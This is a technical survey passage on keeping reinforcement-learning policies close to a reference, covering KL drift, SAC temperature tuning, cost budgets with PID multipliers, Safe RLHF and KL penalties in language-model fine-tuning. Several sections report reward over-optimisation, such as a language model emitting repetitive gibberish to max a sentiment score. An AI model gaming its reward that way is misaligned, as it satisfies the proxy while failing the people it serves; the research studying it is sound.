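If the action is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moving the mean by m gives a divergence of m²/2. TRPO's limit of 0.01 nats therefore allows the mean to move by 0.141 per step. After 100 such steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the divergence from the original policy is 100 nats, although the divergences of the individual steps add up to only 1 nat. Here, n equal steps in one direction produce n² times the divergence of one step, while steps that alternate in direction cancel.

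The performance guarantee also covers one update at a time. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that a TRPO update can reduce the expected total reward by at most

√(2k) γA / (1 − γ)²

where A is now the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With k = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400 times A. Even that loose bound starts afresh after every update, so the losses it allows can accumulate.

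Drift is no problem for a robot that starts with random movements, because nobody wants to preserve them.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has a fixed anchor, the uniform distribution. It maximises

E[Σ (r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)))]

where α is the temperature and the sum runs over the steps of a path. Because the bonus covers the whole path, the policy gains by moving to states in which it can act randomly later without losing much reward. Methods that randomise only the current action leave this out.

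Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, built an algorithm called soft Q-learning on three equations:

V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here Q includes future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. The policy has the form of a Boltzmann distribution with −Q as the energy. In physics, this distribution gives the probability of each state of a system from its energy and temperature. The policy is also the exponential tilt of a uniform base, with long-run value in place of immediate reward.

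Suppose there are three actions with Q values of 0, 1 and 2, and α = 1. The integral becomes a sum, so V = log(1 + e + e²) = 2.41. This is the policy's average Q of 1.58 plus its entropy of 0.83. As α approaches zero, V approaches 2, the value of the best action. The equation for Q averages over next states outside the logarithm, so lucky transitions that the policy can't control don't inflate Q.

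Soft Q-learning repeatedly updates Q and V until they are consistent with each other. With continuous actions, the integral is too hard to compute exactly and the Boltzmann policy is too hard to sample from exactly. Haarnoja and colleagues estimated the integral from sampled actions and trained a separate network to turn random noise into actions with approximately the right distribution.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, uses a simpler kind of policy, often a Gaussian. It alternates between two tasks. One is to estimate Q for the current policy, using stored experience. The other is to bring the policy closer to the Boltzmann distribution by minimising

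KL(π(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s, ·)/α) / Z(s))

Z(s) doesn't depend on π, so the algorithm never has to calculate it. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of actions and exact calculations, the alternation converges to the best policy of the chosen kind. The neural network version only approximates this procedure. Using a Gaussian is also a restriction, because it has a single peak. If steering left and right around an obstacle are equally good, the Boltzmann policy does each half the time, but a Gaussian can't do so without sometimes steering into the obstacle.

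### Setting the temperature from an entropy target

The effect of a fixed temperature, like that of a fixed β, depends on the scale of the rewards. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018), three standard simulated robots learned well when the rewards were multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10, but a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, needed a factor roughly a hundred times larger. The right temperature can also change during training. In one of the standard tasks, the entropy fell slowly under a fixed temperature as the Q values grew.

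Their solution is to maximise reward alone, subject to a minimum average entropy H̄:

E[−log π(a|s)] ≥ H̄

The average is over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. With α as the multiplier, the Lagrangian is the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant, and SAC can optimise it as before. The temperature follows the rule

new α = α − η (H(π) − H̄)

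where η is a small step size. If the policy is more random than the target, α falls. If it is less random, α rises.

The Minitaur has eight motors, and the usual target would be −8. Suppose α is 0.2 and the average of log π(a|s) over a batch is 5, so the entropy is −5. The policy is 3 nats too random. With a step size of 0.01, the new temperature is

0.2 − 0.01 × (−5 + 8) = 0.17

If the entropy had been −11, the temperature would have risen to 0.23. In practice, the algorithm stores and updates log α, so α can never become negative. It updates the Q networks, the policy and the temperature in turn, one step each. Haarnoja and colleagues say that alternating updates this way is not guaranteed to reach the best solution but worked well in their tests.

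Entropy can be negative because the actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. The usual target is −dim(A), or −1 for each dimension of the action. An entropy of −1 corresponds to a uniform distribution of width 0.37, or to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If each motor command runs from −1 to 1, the target allows the policy to diverge from uniform noise by log 2 + 1 = 1.69 nats per motor, or 13.5 nats for all eight.

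The target is a convention that depends on the units. If the commands ran from −10 to 10, an entropy of −1 would mean a spread over less than 2% of the range instead of 18%. The convention works partly because designers usually scale actions in similar ways and partly because the target doesn't have to be exact. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a wide range of targets gave good results, and this range was essentially the same for the Minitaur as for the standard robots.

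*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account, still gives −dim(A) as the target and suggests a more conservative setting where safety is critical. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training, from −1 to −1.9 per dimension, so that the policy explores widely at first and becomes more precise later.

A target can also be impossible to reach. With three discrete actions, for example, entropy can't exceed 1.10 nats, so if the target were 1.2, every update would raise α until the reward hardly affected the policy. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) warns that the temperature then grows without limit, and that this could happen even with a target that looks reasonable if the agent gets caught in a loop of states that offer few actions.

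### A robot that learned to walk

A physical robot is a good test of automatic tuning because each failed setting wastes time and may damage the machine. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a real Minitaur robot from scratch, without a simulator. It learned to walk on flat ground in about 400 attempts over two hours, and reached 0.32 metres (about 0.8 body lengths) per second. The trained policy also handled a slope, wooden blocks and steps, none of which it had encountered in training. It succeeded in all ten repetitions of these tests and recovered from all ten pushes.

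The evidence for the temperature rule itself comes mainly from simulation, where SAC with automatic tuning learned to walk using the same settings as on the standard tasks. SAC with a fixed temperature needed a search over candidate values, which used about ten times as much data as a single run.

Haarnoja and colleagues attribute the robot's robustness to the randomness of its training. In simulation, their policy withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons, compared with 130 for the best policy from 1,000 PPO runs. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to entropy. An entropy target doesn't rule out dangerous actions, and the researchers name the lack of a safety layer as one of the main obstacles to training larger robots this way.

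### A target for the whole path

*Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes two main criticisms of SAC's temperature rule. SAC's Q values include entropy bonuses multiplied by α, so the values the Q network is trained to predict change whenever α does. The rule also measures entropy one step at a time, without accounting for randomness in later steps. The paper's further objection, that SAC demands the same entropy in every state, is mistaken, because the constraint in the walking-robot paper applies to the average and is meant to let entropy vary between states.

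Their alternative learns two separate estimates, one of future reward and one of future entropy, neither of which includes α. The temperature then adjusts until the total entropy along a path meets a budget:

E[Σ γᵗ H(π(·|sₜ))] = ρ H̄ / (1 − γ)

where H̄ is the usual one-step target and ρ scales it. The division by 1 − γ turns a target for one step into a discounted total. SAC's rule averages over stored states, many of which come from earlier policies. The new rule predicts the entropy of the states that the current policy will go on to visit.

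Zhan and colleagues added these changes to DSAC-T, an improved version of SAC, to make DSAC-E. They tested it on eight simulated tasks with five runs each, and it matched or beat seven other algorithms on every task. Its average return was 22% above the next best on Ant, 21% on Walker2d and 16% on Humanoid. Its 7% lead on Hopper was well within the variation between runs.

However, they used ρ = 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d and ρ = 1 for the rest, because these two robots fall over easily when their actions are too random. Since H̄ is negative, a larger ρ lowers the entropy target. At ρ = 20, the target is −20 nats per action dimension at each step, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval two billionths wide. If the policy stays more random than that, the update keeps lowering α until the entropy bonus has almost vanished. Some of the gain on these tasks may therefore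 come from turning the bonus off.

An experiment on Humanoid separates the changes:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T, ρ = 1 | 10,829 |
| DSAC-T, ρ = 20 | 11,455 |
| With separate estimates of reward and entropy | 11,786 |
| With the path budget as well (DSAC-E) | 12,542 |

Changing the target accounts for over a third of the improvement, and the path budget for a little under half. The gain from separating the estimates is smaller than the variation between runs. On Ant, DSAC-E did much better with ρ = 1, so the method can help without a special target. But on Humanoid its return ranged from 11,382 to 12,542 depending on ρ, so designers may again have to tune a number for each task.

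Zhan and colleagues also argue theoretically that a lower entropy budget raises the upper bound on the return. A higher bound allows a higher return but doesn't guarantee one, so the experiments are needed to show whether the policy achieves it.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline learning, the algorithm has a fixed set of data and can't collect more. If it overestimates the value of an action that isn't in the data, it can't try the action and correct the mistake. Many methods therefore penalise divergence from the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. The behaviour policy stays fixed during training, so the penalty applies to the learned policy's total drift from it.

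*Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) trains a network to imitate actions in the data, then uses a dual function like MPO's to find the temperature that keeps the improved policy within a set divergence of this network. It approximates the network's action distribution in each state with only 20 samples. Because this approximation is crude, the method can also limit how far the policy moves from the previous one, to keep it from converging too quickly.

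Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a general framework called BRAC and used it to compare fixed and adaptive weights on the divergence from the behaviour policy. They found no clear advantage in adapting the weight. An adaptive method still needs a target, and with only one data set to learn from, a good target may be no easier to find than a good weight.

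## 2017–2024: cost budgets in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning measure harm, such as a robot running into people, as a separate cost with its own budget. They do this because a limit on divergence or entropy restricts how far a policy moves or how predictable it becomes, but not how often it causes harm.

### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary sequential decision problem with one or more cost functions added. With a single cost c, the task is to maximise

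E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ b

where the sums run over an episode, one attempt at the task, and b is the cost budget. (Some papers discount later steps.) If the cost is 1 for each step a robot spends in an unsafe place, b = 25 allows 25 such steps per episode on average.

A policy can meet a KL budget while exceeding a cost budget, or the reverse. In the example with actions A, B and C, suppose that C is harmful and has a cost of 1, A and B have no cost, and the cost budget b is 0.2. The tilted policy at β = 1 stays within a KL budget of 0.335 nats, but it picks C 37% of the time, so its expected cost is 0.37. The best policy under the cost budget alone picks B 80% of the time and C 20%. Its expected reward is 1.2, but it never picks A, the most likely action under the base, and its divergence is 1.25 nats. If A were the only harmful action, the base would have an expected cost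 of 0.7 at zero divergence.

A KL budget is useful when designers trust the base and can't list everything that might go wrong. If they don't trust the base, a cost budget still works, but only against harms that someone has defined and measured.

The usual way to enforce a cost budget is to maximise

E[r] − λ (E[c] − b)

where the multiplier λ is the price, in reward, of one unit of cost. A fixed price can be a poor substitute for the budget. In the example, the actions are worth 0, 1 and 2 − λ. The best policy always picks C if λ is below 1 and always picks B if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, all mixtures of B and C score the same, so no price singles out the 80/20 mixture. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise construct a problem in which no weighting of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. Their remedy is to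 give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier while the policy acts. In the three-action example, λ would hover around 1, and the policy would switch between B and C in the right proportions.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a method, CPO, that computes the price afresh at every update. It uses data from the current policy to estimate how a new policy π would change the reward and the cost. It then maximises the estimated reward subject to two limits:

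J(π_old) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ b

KL(π‖π_old) ≤ k

Here J(π_old) is the current policy's expected cost, and A_c(s, a) is how much more cost action a leads to in state s than the policy's average there. The second limit is a trust region.

CPO uses the same small-step approximation as TRPO, so before each step it only has to find one multiplier per limit. If no step inside the trust region meets the cost limit, CPO ignores the reward and moves in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

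Achiam and colleagues prove a bound for cost similar to the one on how much reward a TRPO update can lose. The exact CPO update exceeds the cost budget by at most the same expression, where A is now the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With their settings, k = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this is about 5,600 times A. The budgets in their experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10, so the bound gives little practical assurance and the experiments matter more.

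In these experiments, simulated robots learned to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the budget on all five tasks and mostly held it there. With a learned multiplier and the same trust region, the cost usually ended within the budget, but the method overshot or overcorrected on the way. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations on the two simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. With a fixed penalty, the results were very sensitive to its size. When a four-legged robot ran in a circle, a penalty of 1 led to huge costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

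On four of the five tasks, the algorithms constrained the cost plus a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. CPO almost met the true limit without this safety margin. However, on the later Safety Gym benchmark, simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better, which gave researchers a reason to improve the multiplier.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The standard update is

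new λ = max(0, λ + η (J − b))

where J is the policy's measured cost and η is a step size. Let e = J − b be the excess cost. While λ is positive, it accumulates past excesses, so dλ/dt = ηe.

The policy takes time to respond. Each update shifts it only a little, so λ determines how fast the cost falls, not its level. At some value λ*, the pressure to earn reward and the pressure to avoid cost balance. The simplest model is

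de/dt = −a (λ − λ*)

where a measures how strongly the policy responds. Differentiating this and substituting for dλ/dt gives

d²e/dt² = −aη e

This is the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring. The excess cost oscillates forever, with a period of 2π/√(aη).

Suppose a = 1, η = 0.01, and training starts with λ = λ* and a cost 10 above the budget. The cost then oscillates between 10 above and 10 below the budget, completing a cycle about every 63 updates. λ grows while the cost is over budget, so it peaks when the cost first returns to the budget. The high λ then pushes the cost below the budget, and λ starts to fall. The average cost over a full cycle is exactly b, but the policy is over budget half the time.

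The remedy is to make λ depend on the current excess as well as on the accumulated one:

λ = K_P e + η ∫ e dt

Now dλ/dt = K_P de/dt + ηe, and the same substitution gives

d²e/dt² + aK_P de/dt + aη e = 0

The new middle term acts as friction. With K_P = 0.2 in the example, the cost reaches the budget after about 10 updates, dips to 1.4 below it, and then settles. The proportional term lowers λ as soon as the cost starts to fall, even while the cost is still over budget.

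*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) derives the general version, building on a 1988 analysis by John Platt and Alan Barr. In this version, the curvature of the reward and cost can supply some damping, so oscillations in practice may die out even without the proportional term, which can only add to that damping.

### A PID controller for the multiplier

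Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier with a PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, a standard engineering method for holding a quantity near a target:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D)

I is the running sum of excesses, with a floor at zero. D is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost has just risen from 30 to 35, and I is 200. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.001 and K_D = 0.1, λ is 0.1 × 10 + 0.001 × 200 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.7. If the cost then drops to 20, λ falls to zero. The standard update, with the same K_I, would have lowered λ only from 0.2 to 0.195.

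They tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The main comparison used four tasks, with budgets of 25 for a simple point robot, 50 for a car, and 50 and 200 for a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Over four runs per setting, proportional control reduced total violations on all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. In one of the four-legged robot's tasks, the cost oscillated under the standard update at every budget from 50 to 200. Setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations and kept the reward high.

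Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the four-legged robot tasks and reduced it in the point-robot and car tasks. In all three, it made the cost approach the budget more gradually.

The controller's settings still depend on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the right λ by ten. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Training was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

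Later tests suggest that the controller is harder to tune than these results imply. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate on one task was 51% with K_D = 1 and 99.8% with K_D = 0.001. On another task it was above 99% for all three values tried. *LOCU* (2026) reports that the controller tracked multiple simultaneous cost limits stably only in a narrow range of settings. The derivative term also has less theory behind it. *SPPID* (2026) cites a proof that proportional–integral control is equivalent to an established optimisation method, but calls adding derivative action with guaranteed convergence an open question.

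Damping the multiplier doesn't recover all the lost reward either. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies tasks whose conditions change slowly and periodically, which can lock the multiplier into an extra oscillation. The oscillation lowered the reward, although the policy stayed within its cost limit. In one setting, PID control prevented the locking in 48 of 50 runs but recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the reward that the standard multiplier lost.

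### What an expected-cost limit leaves open

Even a perfectly enforced budget limits only the average cost per episode. With b = 25, a policy can meet the budget with 99 episodes that have no cost and one that has a cost of 2,500. Limiting the average is the wrong constraint if that large cost stands for a fatal accident.

The policy may also meet the budget only at the end of training. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs for multiplier methods require the multiplier λ to change more slowly than the policy. The policy may therefore exceed the budget many times before the penalty takes full effect, which can do harm if it is training on a factory floor rather than in a simulator.

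Finally, the algorithm works with an estimate of the cost. Achiam and colleagues found that one method of estimating actions' long-run cost greatly exaggerated the cost gradient for the more complex robots, which led CPO to take unsafe steps. Errors in a learned cost function can be worse, because maximising reward under a cost limit tends to favour actions whose cost the function underestimates, which is another case of over-optimisation, with the learned cost as the proxy.

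State-wise constraints address the problem with averages by applying the limit in every state. In *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) limit expected cost and contrast their method with several that use state-wise reachability constraints. These constraints concern whether the agent can avoid ever reaching a violation. For example, a car must stay off a cliff edge and must not approach it too fast to stop.

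The stricter limit can reduce the achievable reward. A policy that never incurs any cost also satisfies every expected-cost budget, so the best such policy can't earn more reward than the best policy under a budget. In the example, banning C lowers the highest possible reward from 1.2 to 1. The loss can be much larger when every useful action carries some risk. For example, a delivery robot that must never risk touching anyone might have to stand still in a busy corridor. State-wise methods also need an accurate cost estimate.

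### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost budget. It fitted a reward model to crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness and a cost model to their separate judgements of harm. The cost model is trained to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

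Dai and colleagues first write the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. They then limit the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that each response is safe. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The lower limit adds a safety margin, but very low costs on some responses can still offset harmful ones.

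A KL penalty with β = 0.1 anchors the model to its starting point in each round. Dai and colleagues put half of the penalty in the reward and half in the cost, then divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. The result is

(r − λc) / (1 + λ) − 0.05 × log-ratio

The weight of the penalty is therefore constant while λ shifts the balance between helpfulness and harm. Relative to helpfulness alone, the weight is 0.05 (1 + λ) per nat, so it rises when the model is over its cost budget. Each round uses the latest model as its base, so the penalty doesn't cap the total drift over three rounds. An additional loss on examples from the model's original fine-tuning data also limits drift.

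The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. The share of responses that humans labeled harmful on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Some of this improvement may come from the new data in each round and the adversarial prompts that the researchers added from the second round. The researchers tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the best fixed weights did worse than the adaptive λ, with GPT-4 as the judge.

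The cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the later rounds. At that error rate, a low average score from the model is weak evidence of safety, so the human labels are the main evidence.

### Constrained RLHF

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) constrained the rewards themselves. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity.

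As training raised either reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The researchers call the turning point a proxy point. The best combination of the two rewards differed from their separate proxy points, so the researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores and used the two reward values at its peak as targets.

Two of their methods reverse the usual roles of reward and divergence by minimising KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the original GPT-2, subject to reaching the reward targets. With one reward, the solution is again an exponential tilt, and the multiplier on the reward is 1/β. In the three-action example, a target of 1.02 gives the tilt at β = 1, with a divergence of 0.34 nats. No fixed budget caps the divergence, so harder targets increase it.

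One of the two methods treats the targets as minimums, so one reward can still drift past its proxy point while training improves the other reward. The second method requires each reward to equal its target, and its multipliers can become negative and push a reward back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraining the rewards improved the evaluation score. However, finding the targets requires measuring true quality repeatedly, either over several training runs or, to save compute, during a single run. The results also come from one small model and automatic measures.

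### Finding λ before training

Updating λ during training means fitting a large model to an objective that keeps changing. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) compute λ first and then train the model once. They require the trained model's average safety score to exceed the base model's by a set margin, and they use a KL penalty with a fixed β to keep the trained model close to the base. The margin is equivalent to a limit b on the average cost, set relative to the base model's average cost.

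For any λ, the best policy is the exponential tilt of the base with r − λc as the reward. The dual function therefore has a closed form, much like the one in REPS:

g(λ) = λb + β log Σ π₀(a) exp((r(a) − λc(a))/β)

With many prompts, the logarithm is averaged over them. Minimising g over λ ≥ 0 requires only responses from the base and their reward and cost scores. In the example where C is harmful, with β = 1 and b = 0.2, g is 0.68 at λ = 0, falls to its minimum of 0.61 at λ = 0.87, and rises to 0.70 at λ = 2. At the minimum, the policy picks A 45% of the time, B 35% and C 20%, and its divergence from the base is 0.14 nats.

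The KL penalty also removes the sudden switch from C to B at λ = 1. The probabilities change smoothly with λ, and more steeply when β is small.

Huang and colleagues tested the calculation on responses from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B to 1,000 prompts, scored by the cost model from Safe RLHF. The value of λ converged quickly, and they report that the dual calculation predicted well how much safer the trained models became. The calculation assumes that training gets close to the ideal tilt and that the sample contains the kinds of responses the tilt favours. If the base gives safe, helpful answers to some prompt only once in a million tries, a sample of 128 responses will almost certainly contain none. Kappen's estimates from uncontrolled paths failed for the same reason when few paths reached a slit.

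## 2017–2023: keeping language models close to their starting point

Reinforcement learning can damage what a model has already learned from human work, a risk that is smaller for a robot that starts with random movements. For such pretrained models, researchers used the original model as a fixed reference and penalized the policy for its total drift from it.

### KL control for a melody model

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; published at a conference in 2017) started with a network trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of their notes were in excessively repeated runs. To correct these faults, the researchers rewarded the network for following rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. They considered the rules an incomplete measure of good music, so they also wanted the network to retain what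 it had learned from real songs.

Drawing on the control theory of Todorov and Kappen, they treated the pretrained network as the base and maximised

E[r]/c − KL(π‖π₀)

Dividing the reward by c is equivalent to penalizing KL divergence by c per nat, so c plays the role of β. The value c = 0.5 was chosen because the results sounded best.

A network trained on the rules alone soon lost what it had learned from the songs. The average log-probability of its notes under the base fell to −3.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 38 per note. This is about what each note would get if the base gave equal probability to all 38 options at each step. Three versions that used the base's probabilities stayed closer to it over three million training steps and almost eliminated the repeated notes. Listeners preferred the melodies from all three to those of the original network. The listening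 test did not include the network trained on rules alone, so the evidence that it failed comes from the base's probabilities.

One of the three versions added log π₀(a) to the reward but omitted the entropy term that completes the KL penalty. Without that term, the best policy is deterministic. In the example with actions A, B and C, the totals at β = 1 are −0.36, −0.61 and −0.30, so the policy would always pick C. Jaques and colleagues instead sampled notes at random according to the notes' learned values, and listeners liked the results as much as those of the best KL version. Their experiment therefore supports using the base's probabilities more clearly than it supports including the entropy term.

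In another experiment, training a network that writes chemical formulas raised the share of valid molecules from 30% to 36% but lowered a standard score for resemblance to drugs from 0.68 to 0.42. The network had moved towards simple, carbon-rich molecules, which were easy to get right. A KL penalty does little to discourage such a shortcut, because the base model already gave these molecules high probability.

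### Charging each token

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human comparisons instead of written rules. The arrangement that became standard works as follows:

1. The policy generates an answer, one token at a time.
2. A frozen copy of the base computes the probability it would have given each token.
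3. The training program charges each token β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities.
4. The reward model scores the finished answer, and the program adds this score to the last token's reward.
5. PPO updates the policy.

Suppose the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.30 and the base gives it 0.20. The log-ratio is 0.41. If the policy gives the second token 0.50 and the base gives it 0.60, its log-ratio is −0.18, which slightly reduces the total penalty. The two add up to 0.22, the log-ratio for the pair, log (0.15/0.12).

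This works for any length because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [π(text) / π₀(text)] = Σ log [π(token) / π₀(token)]

where each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Averaged over texts from the policy, the left side is the KL divergence for whole answers. An average of 0.05 nats per token therefore comes to 20 nats over 400 tokens. Each token is typically only about 5% more likely than under the base, but the whole answer is typically about 485 million times more likely. At β = 0.02, the total charge is 0.4 points of reward.

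A budget for whole answers therefore means little unless their length is also given. Ten nats averages 0.42 nats per token over a 24-token continuation, but only 0.025 nats per token over a 400-token answer.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the KL penalty on a task that rewarded positive sentiment. The model produced the same meaningless string for every prompt shown, including the words "flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the sentiment classifier rated its output 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus gave more varied gibberish with about the same score. This is good evidence that staying close to the base model keeps the text readable and that randomness alone isn't enough. The researchers asked raters to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, which made the penalty part of the task.

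### A controller for β

In these experiments, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. In theory each β has a single optimal tilt of the base distribution, so at least some of the runs must have ended before reaching it. On a task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of the best possible policy by reweighting samples from the base. After two million continuations, their trained policies earned much less than this estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

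Rewards are hard to compare between runs that end at different KL divergences from the base model. If one run scores 2.0 at 12 nats and another scores 1.6 at 6 nats, the first may have used a better method or may simply have moved further from the base. If both runs end at 6 nats, the one with the higher reward gained more from the same divergence.

For some experiments, the researchers therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

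e = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2. β then rises by 2%, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. A measured divergence of 6.3 nats would raise β by 0.5%. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

Clipping keeps one noisy measurement from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates. If β starts a hundred times too small, correcting it takes about 233 updates, compared with seven under PPO's doubling rule. The policy starts out identical to the base, so the divergence is initially zero and β falls by 2% per update until the divergence comes within 20% of the target. If that takes 50 updates, β will have dropped to 36% of its starting value just when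 a stronger penalty is needed.

Because each update multiplies β, log β accumulates past errors, much as the standard multiplier in safe reinforcement learning accumulates past constraint violations, and β can overshoot for the same reason. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with an adaptive controller in which the reward began to drop midway because the policy had drifted so far that the penalty dominated the reward. A late correction would likely have this effect, although a single run can't establish the cause.

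The adaptive controller still needed tuning. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used one but searched for a starting coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4. It discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats because, in the researchers' experience, larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Even when the penalty works, it doesn't correct a faulty reward. A coding error once led Ziegler and colleagues to train a model to minimise its score while still penalising divergence from the base. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. Because the penalty kept the text natural, the output was worse than gibberish would have been.

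A less dramatic problem appeared in summarisation, where the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, perhaps because copied sentences were quick to check for accuracy. The researchers had wanted real summaries, but the penalty couldn't correct for the raters' preferences.

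### Fixed coefficients in summarisation and InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with their raters and used larger models. They started from models already fine-tuned on human-written summaries and fixed the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.05 in both main runs, which used 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The penalty was meant to prevent collapse and to keep summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained without reinforcement learning. In a separate test of several β values, the policies that optimised the reward model hardest produced worse summaries.

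How strong a penalty of 0.05 is depends on the units of the reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model so that a one-point difference means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater prefers the higher-scoring summary. Under the exponential tilt at β = 0.05, the same point multiplies a summary's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million. A policy at this optimum would produce almost entirely top-scoring summaries. Training normally stops long before that, so the length of training helps determine the divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly remarks that an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

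Values of β from different papers are also hard to compare, because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing β. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 under the base, whereas Stiennon and colleagues only shifted theirs so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which leaves the tilt unchanged.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's extension of the method from summaries to general requests. The base model was GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations, and the KL coefficient β was 0.02. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. However, with the KL penalty alone, reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax".

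Strengthening the penalty did not fully restore the scores on two reading-comprehension tests, and it sharply reduced the reward. The researchers tested values of β up to 2.0, a hundred times the usual setting, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the base.

They had more success with a second term in the objective:

E[r − β log (π/π₀)] + γ E_pretraining[log π(x)]

The new term rewards the model for giving high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data. On the small model, a weight γ of 20 or more restored the scores on the two tests, and the researchers used 27.8 for models of all sizes. The final models still did worse on some tasks, including translation, but raters liked their answers about as much as before.

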